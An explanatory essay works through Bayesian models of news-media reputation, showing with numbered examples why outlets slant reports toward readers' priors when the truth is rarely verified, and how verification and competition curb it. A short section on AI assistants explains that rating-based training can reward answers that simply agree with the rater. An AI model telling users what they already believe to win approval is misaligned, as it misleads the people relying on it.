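# Judging Sources by Agreement: Bayesian Models of Media Reputation and What They Imply for AI Assistants

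## How a reader judges a source that cannot be checked

People learn most of what they know about politics, medicine or science from others, and they can rarely check it. So they judge a source partly by whether its reports sound plausible. Since the 1990s, economists have built mathematical models of this habit, first for workers and company managers and later for newspapers and television. In these models, a source that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to tell people what they already believe. The same problem may arise with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them partly on people's opinions of their answers.

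The main model for news comes from *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. Their 2005 working paper of the same title opens the argument with a newspaper report that scientists have produced cold fusion, a form of nuclear fusion at everyday temperatures. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably had poor information or judged it badly. Even if she turns out to be wrong about the physics, her conclusion about the newspaper is reasonable given what she knows, because inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do, and her own belief is her best guide to the truth.

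Once the truth comes out, a surprising report that proves correct raises confidence in its source, as Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a summary of the research for general readers, points out. But *verification*, meaning that the reader learns the truth after the report, may take years, and for many stories it never happens. Without it, she can only compare the report with her own beliefs. Philosophers and psychologists study the same situation in everyday testimony. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) uses the term "belief-based" for cases where a person revises her trust in a source according to how well its report matches what she already thinks.

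### One report, step by step

A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before she sees the report. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Here the evidence is the content of a report, and the hypotheses are about the source that published it.

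Suppose a local newspaper reports on whether a proposed bypass would have cut traffic in the town. The council has dropped the plan, so nobody will find out. R is the claim that the bypass would have cut traffic, and L is the claim that it would not have. The reader is 70% sure of R, so in Gentzkow and Shapiro's notation her prior θ is 0.7. Their model has two kinds of source. A high-quality source is always right, and a normal source is right with probability π, which is 0.8 in this example. The reader thinks the newspaper has a 0.3 probability of being high quality. This probability, λ, is the newspaper's *reputation*. For now, she assumes that both kinds honestly report what they find.

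She first asks how likely each kind of source was to report R:

- A high-quality source reports R whenever R is true. From where she stands, that has probability 0.70.
- A normal source can arrive at R by being right when R is true (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) or by being wrong when L is true (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). Together these make 0.62.

The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.62, or about 1.13, so a report of R speaks slightly in favour of high quality. To get the new reputation she weights each kind of source by how probable she thought it beforehand:

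(0.3 × 0.70) / (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.62) = 0.21 / 0.644 ≈ 0.33

The 0.7 in front of 0.62 is the probability that the newspaper is normal, which in this example happens to equal her prior for R.

Now let the newspaper report L. A high-quality source would do so with probability 0.30. A normal source would do so with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The likelihood ratio drops to about 0.79, and the new reputation is

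(0.3 × 0.30) / (0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.38) = 0.09 / 0.356 ≈ 0.25

Agreement raises the reader's rating of the newspaper from 0.30 to about 0.33, and disagreement lowers it to about 0.25. In both cases, the reader has learned nothing new about the newspaper's methods, staff or record.

The effect depends on how strongly she leans. In general an honest high-quality source reports R with probability θ and an honest normal source with probability θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π). As θ rises, the first quantity climbs faster than the second, because a normal source's reports follow the truth more loosely. The same arithmetic, with λ and π unchanged, gives these reputations:

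| Reader's prior for R | After a report of R | After a report of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

A reader with no opinion learns nothing about the newspaper from a single unverified report. If she is almost certain, agreement improves her view of the newspaper only slightly, since she expected it from almost any competent source, but a contradiction ruins the newspaper's reputation with her. Cold fusion belongs in the bottom row. Gentzkow and Shapiro confine their analysis to priors below π, where a normal source's information is still worth having, but Bayes' rule works the same way outside that range. As π, the accuracy of normal sources, approaches 1, agreement becomes less useful for telling the two kinds of source apart.

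The report also changes the reader's belief about the bypass. Her belief in R rises from 70% to about 93% after a report of R and falls to about 28% after a report of L. A report of L lowers her opinion of the newspaper but still persuades her, because even then she thinks the newspaper is much more likely to be right than wrong.

### Whether people reason this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested the pattern on everyday topics in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In one experiment, 131 people, most of them recruited through Lund University's mailing lists, rated the reliability of various speakers from 0 to 10, then read a claim from each speaker and rated the speaker again. One speaker, Michael, was described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. He recommended either plenty of fluids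 or valium for a severe cough. Nobody told the participants which claims were true. Rated reliability rose by 0.45 points on average after expected claims and fell by 1.12 after unexpected ones.

A replication with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, confirmed the rise (0.51 points). The fall shrank to 0.20 points, with an uncertainty range from a clear drop to a small gain. This leaves the predicted fall in some doubt, though the arithmetic above makes it larger than the predicted rise. A third experiment tested the prediction indirectly by asking 416 people only how convincing they found a speaker's second claim, on a topic they knew little about, such as an invented medicine. Those who had first heard the speaker say something expected rated the second claim 0.64 points higher than those who had first heard something unexpected. They had carried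 a judgment of the speaker from one claim to the next without being prompted.

When an unreliable speaker endorsed a claim, the participants believed it less, as if the endorsement were evidence against it. An honest report from a normal source can never have that effect in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, because such a source is always right more often than not. Some philosophers' models allow for sources that are wrong more often than chance, and Collins and colleagues found that those models fitted their data better.

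### Inference, enjoyment and misreading

When a reader thinks better of a newspaper because it agrees with her, she may be doing any of several things, but in everyday talk people call them all "confirmation bias."

The reader may be inferring accuracy from agreement, as in the bypass calculation. This reader wants only the truth. Agreement matters to her because she is unsure of the newspaper's quality. If she already knew its quality, another report that agreed with her would not raise the newspaper's reputation.

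A reader may instead favor a source simply because she enjoys agreement. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) includes this taste for confirmation in the reader's utility, the economist's measure of how well off she is. A biased reader loses utility in proportion to the squared distance between the news and her belief, so an optimist about the economy dislikes stories that point to a recession. The model has a separate term for her dislike of slanted reporting, so she can know that a newspaper slants the facts and still buy it because she enjoys reading it.

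A third reader misreads the evidence itself. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model a person who takes ambiguous evidence as support for what she already thinks. One of their examples is a teacher who misreads a pupil's work to fit a first impression. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that people do this unwittingly. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, describe one way this can happen: a person uses her prior to interpret an unclear signal, then updates on that interpretation as if it were fresh evidence, so the prior counts twice. In the bypass case, such a reader might take unclear traffic figures for a clear report of R and go from 70% to 93% sure on very little evidence. The Bayesian reader, by contrast, recognizes a report of L as such and drops from 70% to 28%.

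These readers go wrong in different ways. Rabin and Schrag's person ends up overconfident and may become nearly certain of something false. The reader who likes having her beliefs confirmed may hold sensible beliefs and still choose a poor newspaper. The Bayesian reader makes the best use of the information she has, but her judgment of the newspaper can be no better than her prior.

The three readers can look identical from the outside, since all of them may rate a newspaper that agrees with them more highly and buy it again. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue, for example, that a famous 1979 experiment on the death penalty, often cited as evidence of a taste for confirmation, is equally consistent with Bayesian inference. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) adds another motive that has nothing to do with pleasure or error. News outlets have to select and summarise,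 and a reader may want one that selects as she would. A voter who would abandon her party only over a grave scandal is well served by a newspaper that turns against the party only over such a scandal. Gentzkow and colleagues call this delegation. It explains why readers prefer like-minded editing, but it gives an outlet no reason to misstate what it knows.

### A sound inference and a bad incentive

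The reader sees nothing to correct in how she judges the newspaper. Before it reports on the bypass, she expects it to agree with her with probability 0.644, which would put its reputation at 0.326, and to disagree with probability 0.356, which would put it at 0.253. The average of these reputations, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.30, the same as its reputation before the report. She gives the newspaper more credit when its report looks more like a high-quality source's work and less when it doesn't, without raising its reputation on average.

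Suppose the newspaper is a normal source whose reporters started with no opinion. Their research points to L, so they are 80% sure the bypass would have failed. Printing that would lower their reputation with this reader to 0.25, while printing the opposite would raise it to 0.33. No one will ever build the road, so the false report can never be exposed, and a newspaper that depends on future sales has a reason to publish it. Over ten unrelated stories on which the reader is 70% sure, a newspaper that always took her side would raise its reputation from 0.30 to about 0.59, provided she kept believing that it reported honestly.

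A reader who trusts every report gives the source a reason to *slant* its reporting, departing from its own information in the direction of her priors. This is true even if each step of her reasoning is correct, so she would be unwise to keep trusting every report. Readers who expect slant give the source less credit for agreeing with them, and Gentzkow and Shapiro solve for the rate of slant at which this caution cancels the source's gain from slanting.

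The reader also learns little from agreement. Averaged over the reports it might make, an honest high-quality newspaper has a reputation of about 0.304 after one unverified story, and an honest normal one about 0.298. If the reader always learned the truth afterwards, a correct report would raise a newspaper's reputation to 0.35 whichever side it took, and an error would reduce it to zero, since a high-quality source never errs. The high-quality newspaper would then be sure of 0.35, while the normal one could expect 0.28, a gap about twelve times as wide. A newspaper would also gain nothing by siding with the reader against its own findings.

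### Ratings of AI assistants

An AI assistant starts as a language model, a program trained on a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to make it useful in conversation, and one common method uses *ratings*. Paid raters or users pick the better of two answers to the same request, or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developers fit a second model to these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher predicted scores. A rating records what a person thought of an answer, while a check of correctness compares the answer with something that does not depend on her opinion. For example, a computer can run the code the assistant wrote or compare its solution to a sum with the known result. Developers also train on checks, but many requests cannot be checked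 quickly. A rating can come close to a check when the rater knows the right answer or looks it up, but often she does neither. A tenant who believes that her landlord must return her deposit may give a thumbs-up to the answer that agrees with her, and the developer receives that rating whether or not a court would have taken her side.

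## The Gentzkow–Shapiro model: how a reputation for accuracy produces slant

In the bypass example, a newspaper could gain by printing the opposite of what its reporters had found, but only because the reader took it to be honest. Gentzkow and Shapiro drop that assumption. In their model, readers know that an outlet wants a good reputation and allow for this when they judge its reports. They look for an *equilibrium*, in which the outlet reports in the way that serves it best given what readers expect, and readers expect what the outlet actually does. Some slant survives in equilibrium if readers lean to one side and the truth comes out rarely enough.

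### The order of events

The model has one outlet and many readers who share a prior. The outlet reports on a question with two possible answers, R and L.

1. Chance settles which answer is true and whether the outlet is high quality, which has probability λ. The outlet knows its own type, but readers do not.
2. The outlet receives evidence pointing to R or to L, which is always right for a high-quality outlet and right with probability π, between 1/2 and 1, for a normal one.
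3. The outlet reports R or L to readers who have already decided to buy.
4. Each reader updates her belief and makes a choice that pays her 1 if it matches the truth and 0 otherwise. The choice might be a vote, or the side she takes in an argument with friends.
5. With probability μ, readers learn the truth.
6. Readers revise the outlet's reputation, and the outlet receives a payoff that rises with it.

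Readers buy the report before they see its content, so the content affects the outlet's income only later, through its reputation. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume only that a better reputation always brings in more income, without specifying how much. One justification is a second round of the same game, in which readers pay more for an outlet that is more likely to be high quality. As signs that real outlets care about reputation, Gentzkow and Shapiro cite two examples. After a fabrication scandal at the *New York Times*, a former chief executive of Tupperware said that every company has to sell the credibility of its product, "but a media company has nothing ...". And in 2004, CBS News apologized for a story about President Bush's military service that relied on possibly forged documents.

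The reader's prior θ lies between 1/2 and π. The lower limit is just a labelling convention, since R is whichever answer readers favour. The upper limit excludes readers so sure of R that no report from a normal outlet could change their minds. The outlet's staff may have a different prior from the readers, but it is also weak enough that their best guess follows their evidence.

High-quality outlets always report what they find. Normal outlets can report either answer, and σ is the probability that a normal outlet reports R when its evidence points to L.

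### When the truth never comes out

Take first the case in which μ is zero, as with the bypass, and keep the earlier numbers: θ = 0.7, π = 0.8 and λ = 0.3. What a report does to the newspaper's reputation now depends on how much slant the reader expects from normal newspapers:

| Slant the reader expects (σ) | Reputation after a report of R | Reputation after a report of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
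| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The top row shows the trusting reader from the earlier example. As she comes to expect more slant, she thinks less highly of the newspaper after a report of R, because a normal newspaper would probably have printed R anyway, and more highly of it after a report of L. If she thinks normal newspapers always take her side, a report of L can only have come from a high-quality one.

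Gentzkow and Shapiro state the general pattern as Lemma 1. Expected slant lowers an outlet's reputation after it reports R and raises it after it reports L, while a stronger prior for R does the reverse. Raising π, the accuracy of normal outlets, moves reputation in the same direction as slant. Because R is the likelier answer, more accurate normal outlets find evidence for it more often, so a report of R becomes weaker evidence of high quality.

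The prior has the same effect when there are more than two possible reports. In a supplement to the 2005 paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro allow any set of reports and any pattern of errors, provided that a report favouring one answer is always stronger evidence for that answer when it comes from a high-quality source. Under that condition, the more a reader already believes an answer, the more highly she rates a source whose report supports it.

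Only the middle row of the table can be an equilibrium. Suppose that reporting R gave the outlet a better reputation than reporting L. Every normal outlet would then always report R, and readers would come to expect this and take a report of L as proof of high quality, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out an equilibrium in which reporting L gives the better reputation. So the reputation must be the same after either report, and a normal outlet must be indifferent between them.

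This condition settles how much slant there is. From the reader's standpoint, a high-quality outlet reports R with probability θ, since it reports R exactly when R is true. If reports are to carry no information about quality, a normal outlet must report R with probability θ as well. An honest one would fall short of that:

θ − [θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)] = (2θ − 1)(1 − π)

To close the gap, the outlet has to report R on some of the occasions when its evidence points to L. Those occasions have probability θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π, so the share of them that it must misreport is

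σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

In the bypass example, an honest normal newspaper would report R with probability 0.62, but it needs to reach 0.70. Its evidence points to L with probability 0.38, so to make up the difference it has to report R in 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21%, of those cases. So when a normal newspaper finds that the bypass would have failed, about one time in five it prints that the bypass would have worked.

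If readers have no opinion, θ is 1/2, the numerator is zero and there is no slant. Slant grows as readers' prior strengthens and shrinks as normal outlets become more accurate. Raising π from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, lowers σ from 0.21 to 0.12. The outlet's initial reputation λ does not appear in the formula. Readers who think one outlet in a thousand is high quality get as much slant as readers who think one in three is, because in either case a normal outlet wants to resemble the high-quality ones.

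How slant affects the reader depends on which answer is true. A normal newspaper with σ at 0.21 is right 84% of the time when R is true, because slant sometimes corrects its mistakes, but only 63% of the time when L is true. The reader weights these by her prior and expects an accuracy of about 78%, compared with 80% from an honest normal newspaper. In general, her expected accuracy is π − σ(π − θ), and the next table gives it for several priors, with π still at 0.8.

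| Reader's prior for R | Slant (σ) | Accuracy the reader expects | Accuracy when L is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The reader in the bottom row gets the most slant but thinks she loses almost nothing from it, because she considers L unlikely. If L is true, a normal newspaper will report it only slightly more than half the time. Readers' own estimates of what they lose to slant are unreliable because most of the harm occurs on questions where their prior is mistaken.

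She no longer learns anything about the newspaper's quality from its reports, and its reputation stays at 0.30 whatever it reports. She still learns about the bypass. After a report of R, she goes from 70% sure to 89%, instead of the 93% she would reach if she knew the newspaper was honest, because the report may be slanted. After a report of L, she drops to 26% instead of 28%. This unwelcome report is slightly more convincing than before because no newspaper slants toward L and high-quality newspapers now account for more of the reports of L.

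### When the truth may come out

At the other extreme, μ is 1 and readers always learn the truth. An outlet now loses its whole reputation if it makes any error, so a normal outlet wants above all to be right. Its best guess is whatever its evidence supports, so it reports honestly.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also close a gap in this argument. If readers gave more credit for being right about R than for being right about L, an outlet might report R even when its evidence pointed to L. But normal outlets would then be right about R more often than about L, which would make a correct report of R less impressive than a correct report of L. Readers would have no reason to give R the extra credit, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium.

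Between the extremes, the outlet weighs two considerations. Take a normal outlet whose evidence points to L. Its gain from reporting R instead is

(1 − μ) × (gain if the truth stays hidden) + μ × (gain if the truth comes out)

If readers expect honesty, the gain is positive when the truth stays hidden, because readers treat agreement with their beliefs as a sign of accuracy. The gain is negative when the truth comes out, because the report of R will probably turn out to be false. As μ falls, the positive case gets more weight, and below some level of μ honesty is no longer the outlet's best choice.

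Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that this level exists without working out an example of it, but the bypass numbers can go straight into their equations. Let the payoff simply equal the newspaper's reputation, and let its staff begin with no opinion, a prior of 1/2. If readers expect honest reporting, the arithmetic runs as follows:

- If the truth stays hidden, reporting R leaves a reputation of 0.326 and reporting L leaves 0.253, a gain of 0.073 from slanting.
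- If the truth comes out, a correct report leaves 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.349 and an error leaves zero. With evidence for L, the staff are 80% sure of L. Reporting R is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.349 = 0.070 and reporting L is worth 0.8 × 0.349 = 0.279, a loss of 0.209 from slanting.
- The gain and the loss balance when (1 − μ) × 0.073 = μ × 0.209, which gives μ = 0.073 / 0.282, or about 0.26.

So once readers learn the truth about roughly one story in four, a normal newspaper has no reason to slant. Below that level, slant σ rises gradually as μ falls, from about 0.06 when μ is 0.2 to about 0.14 when μ is 0.1, and it approaches 0.21 as μ approaches zero.

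The threshold drops to 0.14 if readers are only 60% sure of R and rises to 0.32 if they are 75% sure. The staff's own initial opinion matters even more. If they start out 70% sure of R, like their readers, evidence for L leaves them only 63% sure of L. They therefore think slanting is less likely to be exposed, and μ must reach 0.44 before they report honestly. An outlet whose staff share its readers' outlook thus needs more checking to keep it honest than one whose staff do not, even though nobody at either outlet cares which answer readers believe.

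The threshold would stay low even if a single error did not destroy an outlet's reputation. If high-quality newspapers also erred one time in ten but still reported honestly, an exposed error would damage an outlet's reputation less, but agreement would also improve it less, and the threshold would rise only from 0.26 to 0.29.

The full result is Proposition 1. Whenever μ lies strictly between 0 and 1, there is exactly one equilibrium:

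- A normal outlet reports evidence for R honestly and misreports evidence for L with probability σ, which is always less than 1.
- Where there is slant, it increases with the reader's prior θ.
- For each prior above 1/2 there is a threshold μ* between 0 and 1. Slant is zero at or above the threshold, and below it slant shrinks steadily as μ rises.
- As π approaches 1, slant approaches zero.

The proof rules out slant against the reader's prior. If an outlet reported L when its evidence pointed to R, it would also report L whenever its evidence pointed to L, since L would then be even more attractive. Normal outlets would therefore be right about L more often than about R. Readers would then give more credit for a report of R, whether or not it was verified, so an outlet with evidence for R would do better to report R than L.

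Normal outlets always taking the readers' side would not be an equilibrium either. Readers would then treat any report of L as coming from a high-quality outlet, so a normal outlet with evidence for L would gain by reporting it. As the slant readers expect rises from none to total, the gain from reporting R falls steadily, so it reaches zero at most once.

The value of μ varies widely by subject. Forecasts of the weather, sports matches and share prices can be checked within days or weeks, but the effects of a tax change, the conduct of a foreign war or the state of the evidence on climate change may stay in dispute for decades. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect more slant on subjects that are harder to check. They also treat a rival outlet's report as another way to verify a story.

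### Who would gain from forced honesty

Readers would pay more for honest reports than for slanted ones, and an outlet that charges what readers are willing to pay would earn the difference. It still slants its reports because readers have already paid by the time it decides what to print, and they will judge the report by the slant they expect. The outlet could charge more by promising honesty if readers believed the promise. But if they believed it and the truth seldom came out, the outlet would gain by breaking it.

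In their 2014 survey of such models, Gentzkow and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that outlets can make promises of this kind, for instance through an editorial policy that is hard to change. Under that assumption, outlets that care only about profit do not misstate what they know to rational readers who want information, even if those readers lean to one side. Gentzkow and colleagues single out the 2006 model as an exception because its outlets care about reputation and cannot commit to telling the truth.

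By Proposition 2, if something forced the outlet to be honest, readers could not be worse off and the outlet's current profits would rise. But readers learn something about quality from honest reports, which helps high-quality outlets and hurts normal ones. In the bypass example with no verification, a normal newspaper keeps its reputation of 0.30 at the equilibrium level of slant. Under forced honesty, if its staff had no prior opinion, they would expect to report each answer half the time and the paper's reputation to average about 0.29.

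Gentzkow and Shapiro address this by assuming λ is small. If readers think that hardly any outlets are high quality, no single report can change a reputation much. At λ = 0.01 the normal newspaper's expected loss is only 0.0004, while the gain in accuracy does not shrink. They conclude that forced honesty makes the outlet strictly better off and readers at least as well off when λ is small enough, provided slant does not vanish as λ approaches zero. Readers may gain nothing because the outlet can raise its price by the full value of the improvement in the report. With the bypass numbers, the condition on slant holds as long as μ is below about 0.31.

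Gentzkow and Shapiro word the claim carefully in the abstract of the published article, writing that slant arises "even though it can make all market participants worse off". The proposition does not cover outlets with a substantial reputation, and a normal outlet that cared mainly about its future might well resist being forced to report honestly. The model also includes no one who could force it to. An enforcer would have to know what the reporters had found, and readers who had that information would not need to rely on the outlet's reputation.

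### How much depends on the assumptions

The slant formula describes one of several equilibria that exist when μ is exactly zero. In that case, any strategy that makes a normal outlet report R with probability θ is an equilibrium, and some are much worse than the one behind the formula. In the worst, the outlet ignores its evidence and reports R at random with probability θ. A reader who followed such a newspaper on the bypass would be right 70.6% of the time, allowing for the chance that it is high quality, compared with 70% if she read nothing.

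Gentzkow and Shapiro choose the most informative equilibrium and defend the choice with Proposition 1. If there is any chance of verification, the equilibrium is unique, and it approaches the one they chose as μ shrinks towards zero. This is a good defence for most news, since most questions have some chance of being verified. It is weaker when μ is tiny, because the outlet then has very little reason to use its evidence. The model leaves out the cost of research, and if skipping research saved even a little money, the outlet would skip it.

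A second objection is that the model assumes high-quality outlets are honest, when they too might prefer to flatter their readers. In the supplement, Gentzkow and Shapiro let high-quality outlets report whatever serves them best and find that the original equilibrium still holds. A high-quality outlet knows the truth, so any chance of verification gives it more reason to be honest than a normal outlet has.

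New equilibria also appear, including some in which high-quality outlets misreport part of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro set these aside as unstable. If high-quality outlets began to report R slightly more often, R would become a better sign of quality, which would tempt them to report it even more, and the equilibrium would break down. When normal outlets report R more often, R becomes a worse sign of quality, which discourages them from reporting it more.

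In one equilibrium that survives the stability test, every outlet reports R, whatever its quality and evidence. Readers would take any outlet that reported L to be normal, so outlets avoid L to protect their reputations, and their reports are worthless. Gentzkow and Shapiro exclude this case by definition as "not a particularly interesting equilibrium". That is reasonable if the aim is to explain news that people pay for, but it does not show that a market could never settle into complete conformity. A reader who met only outlets of this kind could not tell that this had happened.

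The model also makes a demanding assumption, that readers know σ. In the bypass example, a normal newspaper slants its reports when μ is below 0.26, whether the reader knows σ or always takes the newspaper to be honest. If she knows σ, her suspicion grows with the slant, which keeps σ at or below 0.21, and the newspaper is right at least 63% of the time when L is true. If she always takes the newspaper to be honest, her suspicion never grows, so the newspaper reports R every time and is never right when L is true.

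Too much suspicion also distorts reporting. If the reader expected σ to be 0.40 on a story that could never be verified, the newspaper would earn more by reporting L than by reporting R, so it would do best to contradict her.

Readers have no obvious way to learn σ. If the truth about a subject rarely comes out, they can identify few of an outlet's errors. They might notice that the outlet agrees with them too often. A reader who is 70% sure of her view on each of fifty unrelated stories, for example, should become suspicious if the outlet takes her side on every one. Otherwise she has to infer σ from the outlet's motives, as readers do in the model. In their survey, Gentzkow and colleagues accept that readers "may or may not know" how an outlet turns facts into reports. Even a reader who knows can undo only some kinds of slant. She can correct for a newspaper that always adds half a percentage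 point to the rate of economic growth, but if it reports some findings of L as R, she cannot tell which reports of R were altered.

Finally, real outlets seldom print the opposite of what they have found. Gentzkow and Shapiro open their paper with three accounts of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News led with the number of Iraqis that American forces had killed. The *New York Times* added that Iraqis disputed the figure, and Al Jazeera reported that the only bodies at the city's hospital were those of civilians. Each outlet chose different facts about the same events. Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that the model is about the impression a report gives of the truth, however the outlet creates it.

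They support this reply with a second version of the model, in which evidence varies in strength and the outlet must report it as simply R or L. This is closer to what an editor does when summarising mixed facts. The outlet reports R whenever its evidence is above a cutoff, so it does not need to choose at random. It sets the cutoff so that weak evidence for L is reported as R. The outlet shifts the cutoff further in favour of the reader's view as her prior strengthens, and back towards neutral as verification becomes more likely.

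Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, and an outlet that always reported the answer its evidence favoured would be right 80% of the time. If readers are 70% sure of R and verification is very rare, a normal outlet with no opinion of its own reports R unless its evidence makes it at least 62% sure of L, so it still reports L when the evidence for L is strong.

The reader expects this kind of slant to make the outlet right 82% of the time instead of 80%, because she already thinks R more likely and would want an editor to discount weak evidence for L. Someone with no opinion would expect accuracy to fall slightly, from 80% to 79%. Gentzkow and colleagues call the reader's preference delegation. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that their results about priors and verification hold when evidence varies in strength, but they prove Proposition 2 only for outlets that misstate a clear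 finding. When the evidence is mixed, forcing an outlet to be neutral could leave its readers worse informed by their own estimate.

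## What competition does in the model, and the rival account from taste

So far the town has had only one newspaper, and the model hasn't explained how the truth comes out when it does. Gentzkow and Shapiro then add rival outlets, which can reveal the truth themselves, and find that competition between independent outlets reduces slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer instead assume that readers enjoy agreement for its own sake. In their model, competition lowers the price of news but doesn't reduce slant, and can increase it.

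### Rivals who expose a false report

Suppose several outlets cover a story. The first reports R or L based on its own evidence, as the lone newspaper did. The others then publish follow-ups, and the model assumes that by then they know the truth for certain. Each reader reads one follow-up or none. The more outlets there are, the more likely she is to find a follow-up she wants to read.

The follow-up outlets also care about their reputations, but they all report honestly because they have nothing to gain by flattering readers. Agreeing with readers improves an outlet's reputation only because normal outlets make more mistakes than high-quality ones, and at this stage neither kind makes any. Flattery would also be risky, since there is always some chance that the truth will come out independently and show that the outlet was wrong.

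For the outlet that reported first, this amounts to more verification. If the truth would have come out anyway with probability μ₀, and a reader sees a follow-up with probability r, then she learns the truth with probability

μ = μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)r

Proposition 3 uses this μ in the single-outlet model. Slant falls as the number of independent outlets grows, and it disappears when there are enough of them.

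The bypass is a poor illustration, since no rival could find out what an unbuilt road would have done. Suppose instead that the question is whether the council hid a traffic study, and keep the earlier numbers, with readers 70% sure that it did and staff who have no opinion. Let the truth come out on its own one time in twenty, and let each rival's follow-up attract a given reader one time in ten, independently of the others. The model then gives these rates of slant:

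| Independent rivals | Chance that a reader learns the truth (μ) | Slant (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 31% | 0 |

Three rivals are enough here, even though more than two thirds of readers never learn the truth.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals know the truth and that readers know this. Rivals with no better evidence than the first outlet would be just as tempted to agree with the reader. A reader who sees two outlets contradict each other, and doesn't know which to believe, can only judge both by her prior. She may decide that the rival is inaccurate, and then its correction doesn't harm the first outlet. The next section discusses a 2025 model of competition among outlets whose readers use their own reasoning to judge them.

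Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider rivals who want to damage the first outlet, perhaps to win over its readers. If nobody can check a follow-up report, such a rival has a reason to call a true story false. If a follow-up must contain proof, and proof is expensive, the rival will not pay to confirm a true story but may pay to expose a false one. Hostility between outlets therefore helps readers when they can be shown the evidence, but may hurt them otherwise.

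### One owner, many outlets

In Proposition 4, a single owner has all these outlets. They are either all high quality or all normal, and readers form one opinion of the whole company.

Suppose the first outlet has printed a false report of R, and a sister outlet owned by the same company learns that the truth is L. If the sister outlet prints L, readers can see that one of the two reports is wrong. A high-quality company is never wrong, so the company's reputation falls to zero. The sister outlet therefore repeats R, which preserves the company's reputation unless the truth comes out some other way.

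Readers learn nothing when a second outlet with the same owner repeats a report, because a high-quality company's outlets would also agree with one another. The first outlet's risk of exposure is the same as if it were the only one, so in the example above a company slants at a rate of 0.18 whether it owns one newspaper or twenty. A regulator who counted outlets without considering who owned them would overestimate how much they check one another.

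The assumption of shared quality matters. If the titles had separate newsrooms, and readers gave each its own reputation, one title might gain by correcting another. Whether the owner allowed it would depend on how much each title's reputation was worth to the company. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention this case but do not solve it.

### Two audiences with opposite priors

So far all readers have leaned the same way. Now suppose half of them are 70% sure of R and the other half are 70% sure of L. There are two outlets, whose staff have no opinion, and each reader can see only one report. She picks the outlet more likely to lead her to the right choice.

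The first case is an outlet with equal numbers of both groups in its audience. If readers expect honesty and the truth stays hidden, a report of R raises the outlet's reputation to 0.33 with one half of its audience and lowers it to 0.25 with the other. A report of L swaps the two figures. The average is 0.29 either way, so the outlet gains nothing by taking sides, and any chance of verification gives it a reason to tell the truth.

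Slant cannot persist with this audience even if readers expect it. Suppose they thought that a normal outlet reported R a tenth of the time when it found L. Both groups would then discount a report of R and give more credit for a report of L, so the outlet's average reputation would be 0.27 after R and 0.31 after L. The outlet would do better to report L, so the readers' expectation would be wrong.

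Honesty can be the outlet's best choice even when its audience isn't evenly split. With the same numbers and a 5% chance of verification, it remains the best choice until about 57% of readers lean the same way. With a 10% chance, the limit is about 66%.

A reader's choice of outlet depends on what slant costs her. The earlier formula for expected accuracy, applied to each group's own prior, gives different answers for the same normal outlet when it slants towards R:

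- a reader who leans to R expects π − σ(π − θ)
- a reader who leans to L expects π − σ(π − (1 − θ))

When σ is 0.21, the R reader expects the outlet to be right 78% of the time and the L reader expects 69%. The L reader thinks her own view is right 70% of the time, so she would do slightly better to trust it and ignore such an outlet. Her only reason to consult the outlet is the chance that it is high quality.

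So a reader who wants only accuracy will choose an outlet that slants her way over one that slants the other way. She would still prefer an honest outlet, at 80%, to either.

Proposition 5 finds that, apart from knife-edge cases, the market can settle in three ways:

1. The audience divides. One outlet has all the R readers and slants towards R, the other has all the L readers and slants towards L, and each slants exactly as much as it would if it were alone with its own group.
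2. Everyone reads one honest outlet. The other would slant if it had readers, but it has none, and so nothing to lose.
3. Both outlets are honest, and each has half of each group.

The honest outcomes are possible whatever readers believe and however rarely the truth comes out. The divided market is possible only if μ is low enough for an outlet with one-sided readers to slant, which means below 0.26 in this example. The model does not determine which outcome a real market will reach. Once the market has divided, though, no reader has a reason to switch, since the only alternative slants against her.

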